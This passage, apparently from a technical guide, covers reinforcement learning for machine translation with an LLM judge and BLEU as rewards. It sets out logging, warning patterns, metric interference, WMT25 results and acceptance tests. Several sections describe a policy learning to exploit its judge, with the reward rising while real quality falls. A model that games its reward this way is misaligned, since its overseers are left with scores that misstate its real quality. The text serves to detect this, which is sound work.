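| Third round | 39.4 / 72.6 | 33.4 / 73.6 | 25.3 / 68.7 | 35.3 / 72.2 |

In the trained directions, BLEU and COMETKiwi rose in every round and ended above SFT. In the untrained directions, COMETKiwi fell in every round, and BLEU either fell or stayed about the same. These losses were smaller than with SFT, but they were still growing when training stopped, so further rounds might have made them larger.

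The paper cites the steady improvement on WMT as evidence that BLEU stabilizes training, but the comparison doesn't isolate BLEU's effect. It tested the preference signal alone on subtitles and the preference signal with BLEU on WMT, where the texts are more formal and the references are existing translations. Training on WMT might have been just as steady without the BLEU output. One more run, either on WMT with only the preference signal or on subtitles with both, would have separated the effect of BLEU from that of the dataset.

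Retraining also takes the most compute of these alternatives. Each round needs fresh translations from the policy and another training run for the 72B reward model, which used 64 processors, compared with eight for the policy. A developer using a prompted judge can apply the same idea with less compute by collecting the policy's latest outputs, finding the bad ones that the judge accepts, and revising the judge's prompt.

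## Watching the run and testing the trained model

The total reward is a poor guide to how training is going, however a developer combines the judge with BLEU. Suppose both scores have a coefficient of 0.5. If the average judge score rises from 0.60 to 0.80 while average BLEU falls from 0.35 to 0.25, the total still rises from 0.475 to 0.525. A developer who plots only the total would miss the fall in BLEU.

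### What to log

Five measurements cover most of what can go wrong:

- the average of each score, before weighting
- the spread of each score within groups
- the share of groups in which the judge gives every output the same score
- the length of the outputs, next to the length of the references
- the policy's distance from the starting model

The spread matters because it helps set each score's effective weight, which can change during training while the formula stays the same.

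The developer can estimate the policy's KL divergence per token from the starting model by sampling outputs from the current policy, calculating each token's log-probability under both models, and averaging the difference. This distance is worth logging even if the reward has no KL penalty. A sudden jump is a reason to read the outputs, though a large distance isn't a fault in itself.

Repetition also takes little compute to measure. Tencent's *Hunyuan-MT Technical Report* (2025) describes translation models that tended to repeat themselves late in reinforcement learning, which could make training collapse. Tencent added a penalty for repeated patterns.

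Averages over training batches also shift because each batch contains different prompts. It is better to score every saved checkpoint on the same few hundred held-out prompts and keep the outputs. Some of these prompts should be worded differently from the training prompts. In early experiments with BLEU and a character-based score as rewards, *Omnilingual MT* (2026) found that training on narrowly templated instructions improved results on similar data but generalized poorly.

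### Warning patterns

| Pattern in the log | Likely causes | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Judge up, BLEU falling | The policy exploits the judge, or it paraphrases better | Compare old and new outputs without seeing the scores |
| BLEU up, judge flat | The policy copies the references' phrasing, or the judge misses real improvements | Calculate BLEU's effective weight, then check names, numbers and negations |
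| Both up, outside measure falling | Both scorers accept the same error, or the outside measure is unsuitable | Have people rate outputs on which the scores disagree |
| Judge saturated, with most groups tied at the top | The scale is too coarse, the judge is too lenient, or the outputs really are good | Have the judge compare a whole group in one prompt |
| Judge and length rising together | The judge prefers long answers | Compare scores for outputs of similar length |
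| Distance and repetition jump | Training has become unstable | Return to an earlier checkpoint and lower the learning rate or strengthen the KL penalty |

The third pattern is the most dangerous because it doesn't show up in the reward. In *RIVAL*, the reward kept rising while the policy's translations moved away from the strong ones. With a judge and BLEU, repeated errors like the mistranslated menu notice could have the same effect.

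### When the judge's score rises and BLEU falls

Suppose the policy at first copies the aspirin reference exactly and later writes the correct paraphrase. Its BLEU falls from 1 to nearly zero, and the judge's score rises if the judge prefers the shorter sentence. A policy that instead learned to write a confident paragraph about patient safety, without mentioning aspirin, would produce much the same log, because its BLEU would also be near zero and a weak judge might score it highly.

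Yan and colleagues' hotel translations are a clear failure, but other published results, such as the drop in BLEU when Feng and colleagues trained on COMETKiwi alone, are hard to interpret.

To tell whether the policy has learned to paraphrase or to exploit the judge, a developer can take two checkpoints and pick the 50 prompts on which the judge's score rose and BLEU fell the most. A reader then sees both outputs for each prompt in random order, without the scores, and says which is better and why. If the later outputs usually win, the policy has probably learned to paraphrase. If the same phrases turn up in answers to unrelated prompts, it has probably learned to exploit the judge. These prompts are extreme cases, so the result explains why the judge's score rose as BLEU fell but does not measure the policy's overall quality.

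A second LLM can help sort the outputs but should not make the final judgment on them. In Liu, Yu and colleagues' experiment with reasoning judges, the refusals that fooled the small judge also fooled larger ones.

### Metric interference

A score stops being a fair test once it has influenced the outputs. Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (*Adding Chocolate to Mint*, 2025) call this metric interference. They studied it mainly in minimum Bayes risk decoding, which involves no training. A translation model writes 20 candidates, and the output is the one that agrees best with the others according to a metric. The table compares this with greedy decoding, in which the model always writes its most probable next token, for English-to-Chinese translation.

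| How the translation was chosen | COMET | BLEURT | BLEU | MetricX (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 87.22 | 72.89 | 44.46 | 1.40 |
| Best by COMET | 88.38 | 72.55 | 40.21 | 1.30 |
| Best by BLEURT | 87.06 | 74.33 | 39.14 | 1.29 |
| Best by BLEU | 87.17 | 72.79 | 44.34 | 1.43 |

Selecting translations by COMET raised COMET by 1.16 points and lowered BLEU by 4.25, while selecting by BLEU did not raise BLEU. A 1.16-point COMET gain ordinarily means that people almost certainly prefer the new translations, but Pombal and colleagues warn that this no longer holds when COMET was used to select them.

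An LLM judge's ratings can also improve while another metric gets worse. When Prometheus 2, a language model trained to judge text, chose the Chinese-to-English translations, its average rating rose from 3.54 to 4.06, while the COMET score fell from 81.58 to 80.78. Scores from InstructScore, another trained judge, also improved slightly, so if the COMET scores were accurate, checking with a second judge would have wrongly suggested that the translations had improved.

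*Overfitting Mitigation via Singular Value Decomposition in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2026) later found the same pattern for every metric tested. In one setting, selecting by BLEURT raised BLEURT by 6.9 points and lowered BLEU by 1.4. Human ratings are rarer in this literature, but *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2024) found that selecting by a single metric improved that metric and related ones without improving human ratings. Selecting by several metrics together could improve human ratings.

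The usual precaution is to evaluate with a different metric. Pombal and colleagues tested this by comparing a system that had used COMET to choose its translations with other strong systems. They measured each metric's agreement with human rankings on a scale from 0 to 1. COMET scored 0.678, while the supposedly independent XCOMET and MetricX scored lower, at 0.648 and 0.652. Neural metrics learn from similar data, so they can share errors. A correction that predicted COMET's score from several other metrics raised agreement only slightly, to 0.685.

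Some gains can be real despite interference. When Pombal and colleagues used COMETKiwi to choose training data instead of finished translations, the model improved on all nine metrics, including BLEU. They did not study reinforcement learning, where interference might fall anywhere between these two cases or be worse than in either.

### A policy trained on a metric and a judge

The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) provides a large test of a policy trained with a prompted judge. Tencent entered one such policy, Shy-hunyuan-MT, in 2025. Its GRPO reward combined the metric XCOMET-XXL with scores from DeepSeek-V3, the prompted judge. According to Tencent, the reward also included the share of the reference's key terms that appeared in the output, a narrower form of overlap than BLEU.

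The WMT25 organizers ranked all systems automatically before the human ratings were ready, and Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in all but one language pair. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) then reported the human ratings for 16 pairs. Shy-hunyuan-MT had the best score of any machine system only in English to Korean, and that lead was not statistically significant. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best overall.

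The separate scores in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025) show which scorers got the order wrong. XCOMET-XL is a smaller version of the metric in the reward.

| Scorer | Czech: Shy-hunyuan-MT | Czech: Gemini | Egyptian Arabic: Shy-hunyuan-MT | Egyptian Arabic: Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XCOMET-XL | 0.639 | 0.574 | 0.388 | 0.267 |
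| COMETKiwi-XL | 0.658 | 0.633 | 0.658 | 0.552 |
| MetricX (closer to 0 is better) | −5.5 | −6.2 | −5.7 | −7.6 |
| GPT-4.1 as judge | 89.4 | 91.5 | 75.0 | 84.5 |
| Command A as judge | 83.7 | 83.8 | 76.3 | 79.5 |
| Human raters | 87.1 | 88.7 | 3.2 | 60.6 |

All three neural metrics favored Shy-hunyuan-MT in both languages, but both prompted judges agreed with the human raters. This supports using a judge from another developer for the final test. However, the judges gave the Egyptian Arabic translations about 75 out of 100, whereas people gave them 3.2. The organizers note that systems tended to write Modern Standard Arabic instead of the Egyptian variety. The judges' prompt named the target language, but the judges evidently still didn't penalize this enough.

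An overlap score can sometimes reveal such a failure. Shy-hunyuan-MT led the automatic ranking in every language pair except English to Bhojpuri, where the organizers used only chrF++, which counts matching words and character sequences. Human raters gave its Bhojpuri translations 1.7 out of 100, the lowest score in that pair. For Maasai, however, chrF++ ranked the system first while human raters preferred several others, so an overlap score doesn't reliably reveal these failures either.

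Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues suggest that the training reward may explain the gap between the automatic and human rankings, but they cannot show this without a version of the system trained differently. Human raters still ranked the system best in ten language pairs among the entries limited to public data and at most 20 billion parameters, so the training didn't ruin it.

### Four judges of the same translations

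The literary translation models of Lin and colleagues, LitMT-8B and LitMT-14B, allow a closer look at related judges. Four prompted judges scored these and four other systems on the same 2,000 passages, on a scale of 0 to 100:

| System | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.1 | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 71.70 | 78.06 | 87.19 | 82.01 |
| LitMT-14B | 69.07 | 74.50 | 88.51 | 82.29 |
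| LitMT-8B | 67.25 | 71.94 | 88.09 | 81.70 |
| DeepTrans-7B | 61.15 | 64.41 | 88.07 | 79.30 |
| DRT-7B | 55.09 | 62.07 | 81.22 | 67.99 |
| Qwen3-8B | 52.77 | 59.96 | 77.17 | 64.22 |

Claude Opus 4.5 scores LitMT-8B 6.10 points higher than DeepTrans-7B, but DeepSeek V3.1 scores it only 0.02 points higher. DeepTrans was trained with rewards from DeepSeek-v3, an earlier model in the same family. DeepTrans may therefore have learned to write in ways that DeepSeek models score highly, such as its classical literary style.

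Compressed scores could also explain the small gap. DeepSeek V3.1 scores the top four systems within 1.32 points of each other, compared with 10.55 for Opus, so it may not distinguish well between good translations. It does separate the weaker systems, and its scores for all six span a range 60% as wide as Opus's. Compressing the whole scale evenly would therefore reduce Opus's 6.10-point gap to about 3.7 points, not 0.02, but compression only near the top could explain the smaller gap.

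The evidence about Qwen3-235B is weaker. It generated LitMT's training data and ranks LitMT-14B above Kimi K2, while Opus ranks Kimi K2 higher. But Qwen3-235B's margin is only 0.28 points, and DeepSeek V3.1, which had no part in LitMT's training, favors LitMT-14B by more. Qwen3-235B also ranks Qwen3-8B last, so it doesn't favor every model from its own family.

Lin and colleagues say the table supports their results. They report that the judges agree on 88.9% of comparisons between systems, and that all four rank both LitMT models above DeepTrans-7B, DRT-7B and Qwen3-8B. This is 80 of 90 comparisons (15 pairs of systems for each of six pairs of judges), and all ten disagreements involve Kimi K2. However, agreement here depends only on which system scores higher, not on the size of the gap, so DeepSeek V3.1's 0.02-point gap counts as full agreement with Opus's 6.10-point gap.

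The table suggests but does not prove that a judge related to the training judge favors the policy. A developer who used only DeepSeek V3.1 as the judge would have concluded that LitMT-8B and DeepTrans-7B were equally good, while one who used only Opus would have concluded that one model was clearly better. Human ratings of the two models could settle which judge's gap is closer to the truth, but Lin and colleagues collected none.

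### References for the final test

The final test also needs new references. If the same model wrote the training and test references, a policy can raise its test BLEU by imitating that model's usual phrasing. References from people or from an unrelated model reduce this risk.

Letting a metric choose the references can introduce other errors. *In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) used seven models to write candidate references for 3,277 documents in 16 language pairs, then chose among them with neural metrics that need no reference. A language detector flagged 154 of the chosen translations as being in the wrong language, but nine of these were correctly in Indonesian and had been misidentified as Malay. Of the 198 translations chosen for Kazakh, 51 were in Russian.

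Penalizing the wrong language removed the problem, but some of the final references were still poor. When the selection had not kept a translation from a leading model, human raters scored the references up to 17 points below the strongest systems. Kanojia and colleagues also found that COMETKiwi's scores correlated at only 0.07 with human scores among the previous year's best translations. Such a metric may detect a collapse, but it can't reliably show which of two good policies is better.

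### A short acceptance test

Before releasing the policy, the developer can run four comparisons on prompts that played no part in training or in choosing the weights.

1. **Simpler alternatives.** The policy should beat the starting checkpoint, the judge-only run and the BLEU-only run.

2. **Repeated seeds.** The chosen reward and the best simpler alternative need at least three training runs each. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of half a point, the difference between two averages of three has a standard error of about 0.4, so a gap below 0.8 points could easily be chance.

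3. **An unrelated judge.** This judge should come from a different model family than the training judge and the model that wrote the training references. It should compare outputs in pairs. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (2026) found that pairwise LLM judgments matched the WMT25 human ratings much better than metrics that score one translation at a time. *Context-Aware Subtitle Translation on CPU* (2026) adds two useful precautions: each pair is judged in both orders, and a result counts as established only if two judges agree. For translation, outputs in the wrong language should get the lowest possible score, as in the evaluation by Liu, Ouyang and colleagues.

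4. **A blind human sample.** People who did not work on the project compare outputs without knowing which policy wrote them. With 200 prompts and no ties, one policy has to win at least 114 comparisons for its lead to reach about two standard errors. Chang and colleagues had only 120 pairs.

Having people rate a sample of outputs is practical. In several language pairs, WMT25 annotators took around 90 seconds per translation for passages of about 100 words. At that speed, two people each rating both outputs for 200 prompts would need about 20 hours in total.

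Human raters may disagree often. At WMT25, the correlation between annotators was 0.96 for Egyptian Arabic but only 0.23 for English to Chinese. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) reports that on some tasks LLMs agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. Given this disagreement, it is more useful to have two raters for each output than one, and to ask them to mark specific errors before giving a score, as most WMT25 annotators did. If the policy wins on the unrelated judge's scores but not with the human raters, the marked errors are the best place to look for what the judge missed.
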